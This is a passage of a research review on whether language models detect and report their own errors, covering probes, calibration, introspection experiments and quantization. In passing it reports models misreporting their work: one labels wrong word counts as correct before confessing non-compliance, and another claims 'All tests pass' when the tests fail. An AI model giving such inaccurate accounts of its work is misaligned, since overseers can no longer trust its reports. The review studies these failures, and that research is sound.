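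In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) based an experiment about readout on the neurological condition. They slightly damaged language models by quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, and asked the models whether anything was wrong with them, whether they were quantized, and how many bits each weight had. The answers were not reliably accurate. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a model's internal activations, could tell the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions apart almost perfectly from the first quantized layer onwards.

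The researchers also showed the models text they had written, as a counterpart to the video that restored one patient's awareness. This did not consistently help, probably because the text gave little sign of which version of the model had written it. Even a probe could barely tell. With training, the models learned to state their precision correctly, but they failed on quantization methods that the training had not covered. Izawa and colleagues add that a patient has lost a working monitor, whereas a language model probably never developed one.

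A more basic problem with calling this a readout failure is that the probe compared the activations of three versions of a model, while each version has only its own. A trace of damage becomes a mismatch signal only if the system also has some expectation that the trace violates.

When the information is relevant to the task, researchers can sometimes find more precisely where it is lost. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) examines sentences in which a model must work out who is doing something, and adds a test between the probe and the model's answer. This test passes the internal state through the model's own output layer, without training a new classifier. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the probe scored a perfect 1.0, but this test and the model's answers both scored 0.79. The probe evidently picked up information in a form that the output layer could not use.

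Models sometimes fail to revise because they copy earlier text, a cause that isn't on the list. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied six small tool-using models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. After a failed tool call and its error message were recorded in the transcript, the models became more likely to make the same call again. Its probability among four possible calls rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, 83% of the effect remained, so most of it came from having the text of the call available to copy. In a program-repair task, the error message did push the models away from the faulty code, but the tendency to copy was stronger.

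The models gave the error some weight, but copying, which was unrelated to their beliefs about their ability, outweighed it. An observer who saw only the repeated call might wrongly infer a low gain. The models were tiny and the copying weakened as they grew, so this may matter less in current systems. Even so, the risk of misdiagnosis is a reason to measure a model's next forecast as well as its next action.

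### When an error counts as registered

An error should count as registered if the model reports it, or if an internal state that encodes the error changes the model's behavior. A probe's ability to detect the error is not enough on its own.

However, the researcher trains the probe, and the probe can use anything that correlates with failure. Hard questions tend to be long, for example, so a probe might predict errors from length even if the model never assesses its answer. If the transcript contains an error message, a probe may detect only the word "error".

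A model may not use the information that a probe finds in it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read three quantities from small networks that had learned to match nested brackets: the nesting depth, a distance, and which bracket was due to be closed next. Removing the information about depth and distance barely affected performance, but blocking access to the bracket due to be closed ruined it.

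Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is not Causality*, found a less absolute version of this in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They broke a truth probe down into features, which are recurring patterns in the model's activations. Of the 100 features that the probe weighted most heavily, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answers were most sensitive. Removing 16 features that were important to both the probe and the answers changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 that were important mainly to the probe and 1% for 16 chosen at random. The features a probe reads can therefore affect behaviour, but they are a poor guide to what drives it.

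Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) give an example of a stronger test in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to trivia questions and asked whether each was right. Then they corrupted the model's representation of the answer, which almost eliminated its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations only at the line break just after the answer recovered about three quarters of that ability. Restoring them only at the next position had no effect, although a probe could also predict the model's verdict from the activations there.

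If such an intervention at one point fails to disrupt behaviour, that does not prove that the model ignores the signal. When Kumaran and colleagues erased the information at the line break alone, the model judged its answers just as well as before, apparently because the end of the answer held a second copy.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a similar requirement from philosophy, Harding's criterion that a system represents something only if it uses the information to perform a task. To count as registered, an error has to affect some behaviour other than the forecast, such as whether the model revises its answer. If "registered" meant that the error had changed the forecast, a failure to update on a registered error would be impossible by definition.

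Reports can also mislead. A model that apologised after every task would report all its failures without having registered any, so reports are evidence of registering failure only if they separate failures from successes. Gemma 3 separated them imperfectly, accepting 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It did act on its verdicts, changing 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and only 27% of those it had accepted.

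### Three timescales

A model can revise within a single answer, as when it detects a mistake halfway through a calculation and goes back. Theron's experiment concerns this timescale. The model may get no outside feedback, so it has to produce the error signal itself.

Within a conversation, a model's weights do not change, but its earlier attempts and their results remain in the text it processes. A model that ignores this evidence may really have a problem with updating. Barkan and colleagues' nine jobs tested learning within a conversation, which is the closest equivalent to asking a patient for a new forecast after a failed attempt.

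Training is different because it changes the weights. Thousands of failures can make a model less likely to fail in the same way, even if it never represents them as evidence about its ability. They will improve the model's forecasts of its own performance only if something in the training depends on those forecasts, directly or indirectly.

A deployed model with fixed weights and no memory cannot use what happened in one conversation in the next. If it fails at a task on Monday and on Tuesday confidently promises to do it, it has no access to Monday's failure and so cannot be disregarding it. A patient who still believes on Tuesday that the arm works did experience Monday's failure, and usually has plenty of other evidence against the belief. The model is more like the imagined patient who feels each failure but forms no lasting record of it, except that the model forgets by design.

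Gumaan produced a small version of this by deleting failed tool calls from the transcript so that the models could start afresh. The models repeated the same call 2.6 times as often as when the failure stayed in the transcript, because they were back in the situation that had produced the call. A fair test of belief updating therefore has to keep the failures in the conversation, or in a memory that the model reads.

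### Overclaiming as a learned way of answering

A model may also overclaim because training has taught it to answer confidently, regardless of what it has registered. This habit requires no pretence, so ruling out pretence, as Babinski could with his patients, would not rule it out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who guess in exams. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The paper also argues that errors first arise where a model cannot distinguish false statements from facts, which is closer to a missing signal.

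Training seems to make models more confident. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Accuracy rose, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by about 13 percentage points, and by nearly 3 more with the usual chat format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes this partly to developers optimising for accuracy without measuring whether confidence matches it. Tuning may leave most of the underlying information intact, since the method in *BaseCal* (2026) recovers better-calibrated confidence from a tuned model's internal states.

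The researchers then showed each model a question with a proposed answer, placed either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's. The models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in answers that appeared to be their own, depending on how the researchers asked. A missing error signal can't explain the difference, because the questions and answers were identical in both cases. The result resembles that of the patients who judged their walking more accurately when the examiner asked how he would walk in their condition. But the experiment does not separate the belief-updating account from learned style, because a firm prior in favour of one's own answers would produce the same result as a habit of sounding sure of them.

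Changing the reward is more revealing. If a model earns c for declining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds c. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics this way in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. Adding the reward alone could teach a model to decline everything, so they also changed the training objective to maintain the incentive to succeed. With c = 0.8, the error rate on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, was 8.9%, compared with 79.1% under ordinary training. The success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower. If the model had declined at random, its success rate would have fallen by the same proportion as its error rate, almost nine tenths.

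The models must therefore have had some way of telling which problems they would get wrong. Whether they had it before the training is less clear, because the training could have created the signal as well as the willingness to act on it. Changing the instructions without changing the weights avoids this problem. If overclaiming is mostly a style, asking for caution should remove false claims much faster than true ones. If no signal exists, the model can only become more cautious about everything, and it will not get better at telling true claims from false ones.

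In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI trained a model to follow its answer with a "confession" that is rewarded only for honesty and cannot reduce the reward for the answer. In one example, the model had to write sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words. It labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" although the counts were wrong, then admitted in the confession that it had not complied. The model may notice some errors only when it reviews its work to write the confession. Confessions were also more likely to fail when the original mistake came from genuine confusion, where one would expect the model to lack a signal that it had made an error.

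## Whether language models produce a signal of their own errors

On the monitoring-failure account, a model that reports a broken program as working has no internal sign that anything is wrong. Researchers can check this more directly in a model than in a patient, because they can record every number the model computes. They most often use a linear probe, but a probe that seems to detect a signal of error can easily be detecting something else.

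### Training a probe and checking it

At each layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activations. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the list has 5,376 numbers. To build a probe for errors, researchers put many questions to the model, save the activations at one position in the text and label each answer right or wrong. The simplest probe compares two averages. If μ₁ is the average activation for right answers and μ₀ the average for wrong ones, the direction from wrong to right is w = μ₁ − μ₀. A new activation h then receives the score

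score = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

where m is the midpoint between the averages. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w = (2, 0), m = (2, 1), and an activation of (2.5, 4) scores 0.5. The score is above zero, so the probe predicts a right answer. The second number makes no difference, because the two averages agree on it.

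A probe that takes thousands of numbers as input and is trained on a few hundred examples can separate almost any two groups in its training data, even groups chosen at random. Researchers therefore test it on new examples, usually by measuring AUROC. They can also retrain it with shuffled labels or replace its direction w with a random one of the same length, as Lu (2026) did in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*. If the result stays the same after either change, it has nothing to do with errors.

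These checks don't catch a probe that relies on shortcuts in the questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a test that mixes easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training ended. The model gets the old ones right and the new ones wrong, so a probe that only responds to "2025" in the question looks like an excellent error detector. One remedy is to train a second predictor on features of the question, such as its length, subject and dates, and count only the probe's improvement over that predictor. Another is to test the probe on a new subject, where the old shortcuts should be less useful.

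Difficulty is harder to rule out, since hard questions get more wrong answers. But attempts at the same question can differ in correctness while the question's difficulty stays the same, so the two can be separated. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) groups questions by how many of three other models solved them and compares right and wrong attempts only within each group. Lu used a stricter method, sampling eight answers to every question and keeping only the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, so that the right and wrong answers being compared came from the same questions.

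### Before the model answers

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, placed their probes at the end of the question, before the model had produced any of its answer. They studied six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained each probe on trivia and then tested it on other subjects. For comparison, they asked the models how likely they were to answer correctly, and trained a separate predictor on the text of the question. These are the AUROC scores for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B:

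| Test | Probe | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

On new factual subjects, the probe predicted success clearly better than the question text did, so it must have picked up something about the model as well as the question. On trivia, the question text predicted success better than the probe in all five smaller models, which makes the trivia result less impressive than it looks.

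The probe failed on the word problems, scoring no higher than about 0.60 in any model. Probes trained and tested on the same subject did reasonably well throughout. Llama may therefore have an advance sign of failure on word problems too, in a different direction from the one for trivia, or those probes may have been measuring how hard each problem looked.

Even perfect accuracy from these probes would not refute the monitoring-failure account. The probes detect a model's forecast of whether it will succeed, which corresponds to a patient's doubt about being able to raise an arm. A comparator can detect an error only after the arm has moved or failed to move, so a model could forecast accurately and still produce no signal when an attempt goes wrong.

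### As the model writes a sum

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, pairs of three-digit numbers to add. They recorded its activations at the equals sign, just before it wrote the first digit of the answer. They trained some probes to predict from these activations the digit the model was about to write, and others to predict the correct digit. On a set of 800 sums, about half of which the model got wrong, the best probes of both kinds were more than 90% accurate in the deepest layers. The correct digit could therefore usually be recovered from the activations even when the model was about to write a wrong one.

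A plain linear probe that tries to place the digits 0 to 9 along a straight line failed in every layer. The model arranges the digits roughly in a circle, and probes succeeded when they allowed for this or treated each digit as a separate category. So a probe's failure is only weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

If one probe reads 7 as the digit Gemma will write and another reads 8 as the correct digit, Gemma is about to make a mistake. Sun and colleagues built some error detectors that compare probes in this way and trained others directly on right and wrong answers. Most were over 90% accurate. But the researchers supplied the comparator in the first kind, and nothing in the experiment indicates that Gemma compares the two digits itself. If it did, it could presumably have written the right one.

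Sun and colleagues also tested whether the probe itself was doing the addition. They probed an early layer, where they could read the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. A probe that could add should have found the answer there, but the answer became readable only much deeper in the model. They cautiously conclude that the model holds partial and noisy information about the right answer, which the probe cleans up. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a similar gap outside arithmetic. One probe recovers the right option more often than the model chooses it, while another predicts the model's choice.

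The detectors also worked fairly well on written reasoning. When Gemma solved word problems by writing each addition as an equation, detectors trained on bare sums were about 85% accurate. When it reasoned in ordinary prose, the best detector was 72% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sun and colleagues then used a detector to flag suspect steps in the word problems. Whenever it flagged one, they told Gemma that the step looked suspicious and had it redo the calculation. The detector flagged 178 real errors and 22 correct steps. Gemma fixed 21 of the errors (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps alone. Telling it that the step was "definitely wrong" worked slightly worse. The small gain suggests that the model seldom had the right answer in a form it could use, even with an outside signal pointing to the mistake.

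In ordinary use, such a detector would also raise many false alarms, because Gemma got only about 1% of these sums wrong. In 10,000 sums, a detector that is 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers would catch about 99 of the 104 errors but also flag about 495 correct answers.

### After the answer: one signal or two?

Suppose a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.6 as the capital of Australia and Canberra 0.3, and answers Sydney. In what neuroscientists call a first-order system, the signal that selected the answer also serves as the confidence in it. Sydney is still the strongest candidate after the model chooses it, so the system can't rate Canberra higher. In a second-order system, a partly independent process evaluates the finished answer and may rate Canberra higher. In their April 2026 study of error detection, Kumaran and colleagues compare producing an answer and evaluating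 it to recall and recognition, since someone who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong.

They also argue that a first-order system has no basis for detecting its errors. This seems too strong, because a model whose best answer had a probability of only 0.2 could reasonably conclude that it was probably wrong. Their three predictions are a better test. If a second process evaluates the model's answers, the model's stated confidence should be a better predictor of which answers it later rejects than the answers' probabilities are. Its activations just after the answer should be a better predictor still, because stated confidence may convey only part of the evaluation. Those activations should also predict which errors the model can correct, even if nothing the model says predicts this.

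Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions in a few words, without reasoning, and chose one of ten levels of confidence for each answer. The researchers then showed it each answer, asked whether it was right and had it answer the question again. The model always gave its most probable answer, so no change was due to chance. The researchers applied the probe to the activations at the line break immediately after the first answer. Those activations cannot depend on the later request to check the answer, because the model can use only earlier text.

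The first two predictions held up well. Among Gemma's wrong answers, the probability it had given an answer barely predicted whether it would reject that answer (AUROC 0.53). Stated confidence was a better predictor (0.70), and the probe was better still (0.96). One repeat of the experiment used the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. Another had Gemma judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The analysis of that task covered only the neutral cases, because Gemma hardly ever changed its other answers.

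| Model and task | Rejecting a wrong answer: outward measures | Rejecting a wrong answer: probe | Successful correction: outward measures | Successful correction: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trivia | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Qwen, trivia | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Gemma, sentence pairs | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.86 |

The outward measures combine signals such as stated confidence and the answer's probability, except for the 0.57, which comes from stated confidence alone. The correction columns cover only wrong answers that the model later changed. On trivia, Gemma's new answers in these cases were right about a third of the time, and its overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The third prediction therefore has some support, but the effect on trivia is small.

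Kumaran and colleagues also checked for the usual shortcuts. The words and lengths of the questions and answers predicted Gemma's verdicts only slightly better than chance (0.56). To measure difficulty, they sampled 20 answers to each question and counted how many were right. The direction encoding this count was almost perpendicular to the one predicting the verdict, and the probe still helped to predict corrections after they controlled for difficulty.

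The 0.96, however, measures how well the probe predicted Gemma's verdict, not whether the answer was correct. Gemma accepted about two thirds of its wrong trivia answers, and for most of those the signal after the answer must also have indicated "right". The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was correct. Some accepted errors were still detectable in the signal, since the probe predicted fairly well which of them Gemma would later change (0.87, compared with 0.56 for the outward measures).

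Gemma was also less likely to accept answers that were more obviously wrong. On a subset of 1,929 questions, it accepted 59% of its own errors. When the researchers showed it wrong answers to the same questions and attributed them to a "candidate", it accepted 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of the clearly wrong ones on the right topic and 2% of the unrelated ones. Gemma may have accepted more of its own errors because it favours its own answers, or because it lacked the knowledge to recognise them as wrong. Its own errors come from the questions it knows least about, whereas most of the candidate's errors concerned questions Gemma could answer.

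The signal also affects how Gemma judges its answers. In the restoration experiment described earlier, the activations at the line break brought back most of Gemma's ability to make these judgements. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) took the line-break activations from a question Gemma answered with low confidence and inserted them into one it answered with high confidence. Gemma's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between two equally confident cases did not produce these shifts, so the line break seems to hold a judgement of the answer and not just its content.

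Lu's results make it doubtful that probes like these usually track truth. Lu had four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters judge their own answers, then examined the cases where the judgement was wrong. In these cases, a probe for truth should score right answers that the model judged wrong above wrong answers that it judged right. But when Lu trained the probe on mathematics and tested it on questions about films, or the reverse, it tended to score the wrong answers higher in all four models, even though it was trained only on labels of right and wrong. Lu selected cases where the models were confident in their mistaken judgements, so the result doesn't show how common such cases are. But it suggests that the part of the signal that carries over between subjects reflects the model's judgement of its answer, and so misses errors that the model judges to be correct.

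### Checking a word against the intention to say it

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude models for something very like a patient's comparator. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident, the model typically said it was an accident.

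A model could work out that "bread" was not its own word by rereading the conversation, because the word is an odd response to an unrelated sentence. Lindsey therefore kept the text the same and added a pattern representing bread to the model's activations while it processed the sentence, before "bread" appeared in the reply. To get this pattern, Lindsey recorded the activations when someone asked about bread and subtracted the average for 100 other words. With the pattern added, Claude Opus 4.1 became more likely to accept the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for having chosen it.

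Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern after the word had appeared did not have a similar effect, and any effect from adding the pattern for an unrelated word was smaller. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) warns that models asked whether they detected tampering are biased towards saying yes. But Lindsey asked the same question in every condition, so this bias could not explain the difference between conditions.

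In the comparator's terms, the word the model was about to say is the prediction F(u), and the word in the transcript is the actual result y. Lindsey held y fixed, changed F(u), and found that the reported mismatch changed with it. This experiment is much closer to an efference-copy comparison than the ones on trivia and arithmetic, which did not manipulate the prediction. It also resembles Fotopoulou and colleagues' rubber-hand experiment, except that Claude usually noticed the kind of mismatch the patients with anosognosia tended to overlook.

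Lindsey suggests that the model checks its output against predictions stored at earlier positions in the text, but does not identify the mechanism and stresses that such abilities are unreliable. When Lindsey told Opus 4.1 that a concept might have been injected into its activations, the model detected the injection only about 20% of the time.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports something closer to a running mismatch signal in Llama 3.1 70B. The model's activations track how surprising each new word is, given its own earlier predictions. When the researchers pushed these activations towards greater surprise, the model became less certain about what to write next. However, when asked whether its reply had been tampered with, the model did not use this signal but compared the reply with a record of its intended topic stored with the user's question. As in Lindsey's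 experiment, changing the recorded intention without changing the reply could reverse the model's verdict, even when the researchers made the change after the reply was complete.

Both mechanisms can catch words the model did not intend, but the words in most overclaims are probably intended. If a model means to write "All tests pass" and writes it, there is no mismatch to detect, even if the tests are failing. A patient's comparator also receives feedback from the arm, and that feedback does not depend on what the patient meant to do. In these experiments, the only feedback was text in the model's own reply.

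### Errors that leave no signal

Language models register some of their own errors, at least for short factual answers. Gemma rejected about a third of its wrong answers unaided, and an internal state that influences this verdict was present before anyone asked the model to judge its answer. But monitoring failure can still explain other errors. For most of the wrong answers Gemma accepted, its evaluation seems to have failed too. On present evidence, the model more likely produced no mismatch signal in those cases than registered one and gave it too little weight.

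False beliefs learned in training may be the hardest errors to detect from a model's activations. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, so a wrong answer based on a strong but false association produces activations much like those of correct recall. An example from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues would fit this explanation. Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892, ten years too late, and the answer's probe score was among the highest for any wrong answer.

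The signals are also less dependable on unfamiliar tasks. Kumaran and colleagues' probe trained on trivia scored only 0.59 at predicting Gemma's verdicts on its own answers about sentence pairs, although a probe trained on sentence pairs scored 0.93 on trivia. Gemma also judged its sentence-pair answers poorly, accepting 55% of the right ones and 34% of the wrong ones.

Evidence is scarcest for long tasks, where a false report of success does the most damage. A model can evaluate a trivia answer as a whole when the answer ends, but a program of several hundred lines has no single point at which the model can do this, and its faults may lie in how distant parts interact. G. and Lindsey did not test tasks in which a model's own writing alternates with files and tool outputs, and say they do not know how their signal would behave there.

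Larger models seem to have better signals. Models with about 2 billion parameters didn't respond differently to their own text, and the effect was strongest at about 70 billion. The question-only signal was most consistent in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and Lindsey's results were clearest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in that study. The trend has exceptions. Qwen 2.5 7B rejected half of its wrong trivia answers and the much larger Gemma only 31%, perhaps because Qwen made more mistakes that were easy to spot. Opus 4.1 is also older than the models whose guessing rates opened the comparison with patients, so the signals in current models could be considerably stronger. A model can also have a signal that it doesn't report. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found clear internal signs of an injected concept in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen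 model that normally denied the injection.

However large it is, a model cannot detect an error when nothing in its training or conversation conflicts with the answer. For example, if a programming library renamed a function after the model's training ended, a call to the old name will match both the model's planned output and everything it has learned. Only running the program or reading the new documentation can produce a conflict.

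## Whether that signal reaches what the model says

Gemma 3 27B showed a mild form of readout failure. Its activations were much better than its stated confidence at predicting which wrong answers it would reject. Researchers have reported much larger gaps between a model's internal state and what it says, but have not always shown that the internal state was a sign of error.

### Stated confidence

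Small models often state nearly the same confidence whatever the conditions. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL, a 2-billion-parameter model that takes images as well as text, under 19 conditions such as low light and JPEG compression. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all of them. In one dark condition, the model got only 22% right and still stated 0.87. For the same predictions, a confidence measure taken from inside the model separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.99.

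Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B and tried to close it. On 1,000 trivia questions, the model stated near-maximum confidence 98% of the time. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while a probe on the model's last layer scored 0.805. Cacioli then trained the model to state a confidence that matched how often it got a question right in ten attempts. Following a preregistered plan, Cacioli kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model would not practise wrong answers. Almost every target was therefore 95%, so the model learned to say 95%, and the AUROC of its stated confidence fell to 0.509.

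When Cacioli put the other questions back, the AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774. The model now stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it said 5% and 77% of the time when it said 95%. Training on shuffled targets gave an AUROC of 0.501, so practice at stating percentages was not enough. The probe could detect the signal before any of this training, which suggests that the training mostly connected an existing signal to what the model says. But the training also cut accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, so it changed more than the model's stated confidence. This version was also not preregistered. The failed version may be just as informative, since a model that sees hardly any examples of low confidence in training may not learn to express it.

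Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for where the information gets lost in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen 2.5 7B, one direction in the activations tracked how often the model got a question right over 50 attempts (a correlation of 0.80), and another tracked the confidence it stated. The two directions were almost perpendicular, which Miao and Ungar take as evidence that the model represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

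Miao and Ungar's interventions are more convincing. Pushing Llama 3.1 8B's activations along the confidence direction moved its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from as low as 18% to as high as 86%. When they used a probe to read the accuracy estimate and pushed the stated confidence to match it, calibration improved by a factor of four to seven. This shows that the information is useful, but because the probe had learned from labelled answers, it doesn't show that the model could have read the information unaided.

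They also found that the gap depends on when the model gives its rating. When it rated its confidence without solving the problem, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply, the two directions were opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. This may be related to Xu and colleagues' finding that Claude 3 Sonnet's estimates were much worse after it had answered than before.

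*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small group of components that write high confidence into the answer whether or not the answer is right. Altering only the top ten greatly improved calibration. The researchers suspect that training after the initial text-prediction stage strengthens this default. If so, some readout failures are the same fault as the learned habit of sounding sure, observed in the model's components rather than in its answers.

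A model may answer confidently without having correct self-knowledge to draw on. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that an internal confidence signal drives Gemma 3 27B's decisions to decline a multiple-choice question, and that the model's stated confidence is a lossy copy of that signal. The signal therefore affects behaviour, as it did in GG's corrected reaches. But the activations just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. Even if the model reported such a weak signal perfectly, it would still overclaim.

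### Reporting compression

Izawa and colleagues, whose study takes its name from the patients, examined damage rather than mistakes. They found that models compressed by quantization could not reliably report the compression, although a probe could detect it from their activations almost perfectly. They tested four open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using 240 wordings of each question. The 8-bit versions answered much as the uncompressed ones did. Some 4-bit versions, such as Qwen3 8B's, answered "quantized" more often, but the effect varied so much between compression methods that the researchers attributed it to general deterioration.

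The models' answers contained much less information about the compression. When Izawa and colleagues had the uncompressed model read all three versions' answers, a probe on its activations identified the right version just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

The trace inside the compressed models is probably not an error signal, however. A probe could read it at the end of the prompt, before the model had attempted anything. A comparator's output has to differ between success and failure, but this trace identified the version of the model whatever the question, so it doesn't indicate which questions the model will get wrong.

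The trace also appears where compression does no harm. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, 8-bit compression raised Qwen3 8B's average score by 0.2 points and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 0.1. Failing to report the trace in such cases would not be anosognosia, because the model has no deficit to be unaware of.

Some versions were impaired. A 4-bit method that only rounds each weight cut Qwen3 32B's MMLU-Pro score of 69 by 43 points. If that version still forecast a score near 69, it would resemble a patient with a paralyzed arm who expects to clap with both hands. But Izawa and colleagues asked about its weights, not its abilities, and doctors don't diagnose anosognosia by asking patients which part of the brain the stroke damaged.

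Training did make the trace affect what the models said. For each model, the researchers trained one adapter, a small set of extra weights, shared by the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions. All three versions received identical prompts, so the correct answer could only come from their internal states. Accuracy passed 90% within about 600 training steps and reached 100%, even for wordings left out of training. With three identical copies of the uncompressed model, accuracy never rose above chance.

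The adapter failed on compression methods it was not trained on, where 8-bit versions always reported 16 bits. Accuracy fell steeply even when the researchers kept the same method and changed only how many weights it compresses as a group. Training on two methods did not fix this. After training, uncompressed models became more likely to describe themselves as abnormal. The adapter had apparently learned to label particular patterns rather than to detect changes in general.

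Izawa and colleagues compare this with the selectivity of unawareness in patients, citing a review by Bottini, Magnani and colleagues (2018), *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness*. The comparison is loose, because a patient who knows about one disability and denies another is wrong about an ability, whereas a model that recognises one compression format and not another may be right about everything it can do. For future work, they suggest having a model memorise what its uncompressed state looks like and report any departure from it. This is closer to the patient theories, because it would be a comparator. They propose building one because the models do not seem to have it.

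### Errors planted in earlier steps

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) address the question more directly in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, using a probe that detects wrong calculations. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four linked steps. They also made versions in which one of the model's supposed earlier answers was wrong and later steps carried the mistake forward, for 1,400 versions in all. In an invented example, the model has supposedly added instead of multiplied, found that 12 boxes of 3 pens contain 15 pens, and must now work out what the pens cost. The other errors were answers too high by one, wrong units, answers ten times too large, and percentages taken from the wrong base.

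They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. Probes distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.985 to 0.997, while the best measure based on the models' word probabilities scored 0.57 to 0.69. The models' stated confidence fell at the two ends of the scale, and answers were wrong about as often at one end as at the other. Without extended reasoning, no model hedged in any of its 258 answers.

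But the probes did not predict whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong. A failure here was a problem that the model solved in its clean version and got wrong in its corrupted one. All five AUROCs were close to chance, between 0.47 and 0.53. These figures are imprecise because the models solved only about a quarter of the clean problems, so few cases could count as failures.

Goel and colleagues also preregistered the hypothesis that an alarm lasting several steps would predict failure better than the single strongest alarm. Neither measure predicted failure in any model, and they report the hypothesis as refuted.

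The nearly perfect detection also deserves some suspicion. A probe scored about 0.91 on the average of the input embeddings, which represent each piece of text before the model processes it, so much of the corruption must be visible in the digits and words themselves. Goel and colleagues point out that a probe on the last token's embedding alone scores exactly 0.5, but that score is inevitable if every prompt ends with the same token. A better control was to train probes on four kinds of error and test them on the fifth, which they detected with an AUROC above 0.91 in every model.

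Models may also detect planted mistakes more easily than their own, as Gemma did with trivia, so success with planted ones is weak evidence that models can detect the mistakes they make.

Goel and colleagues next used the probe as an alarm and tried three responses to it. These are the results for 65 corrupted problems with Qwen 2.5 3B, added up over the five kinds of error:

| Response to the alarm | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken |
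|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Have it redo the previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Sample several continuations and keep the one the probe finds least suspicious | 4 | 1 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, sampling continuations corrected four answers and made no correct answers wrong. Redoing the step worked well for wrong units (seven answers corrected, one made wrong) and badly for percentages (two corrected, four made wrong). It also reduced the share of corrupted problems that set off the probe's alarm from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, without a matching gain in accuracy. The state the probe was reading was therefore probably not what made the final answers wrong.

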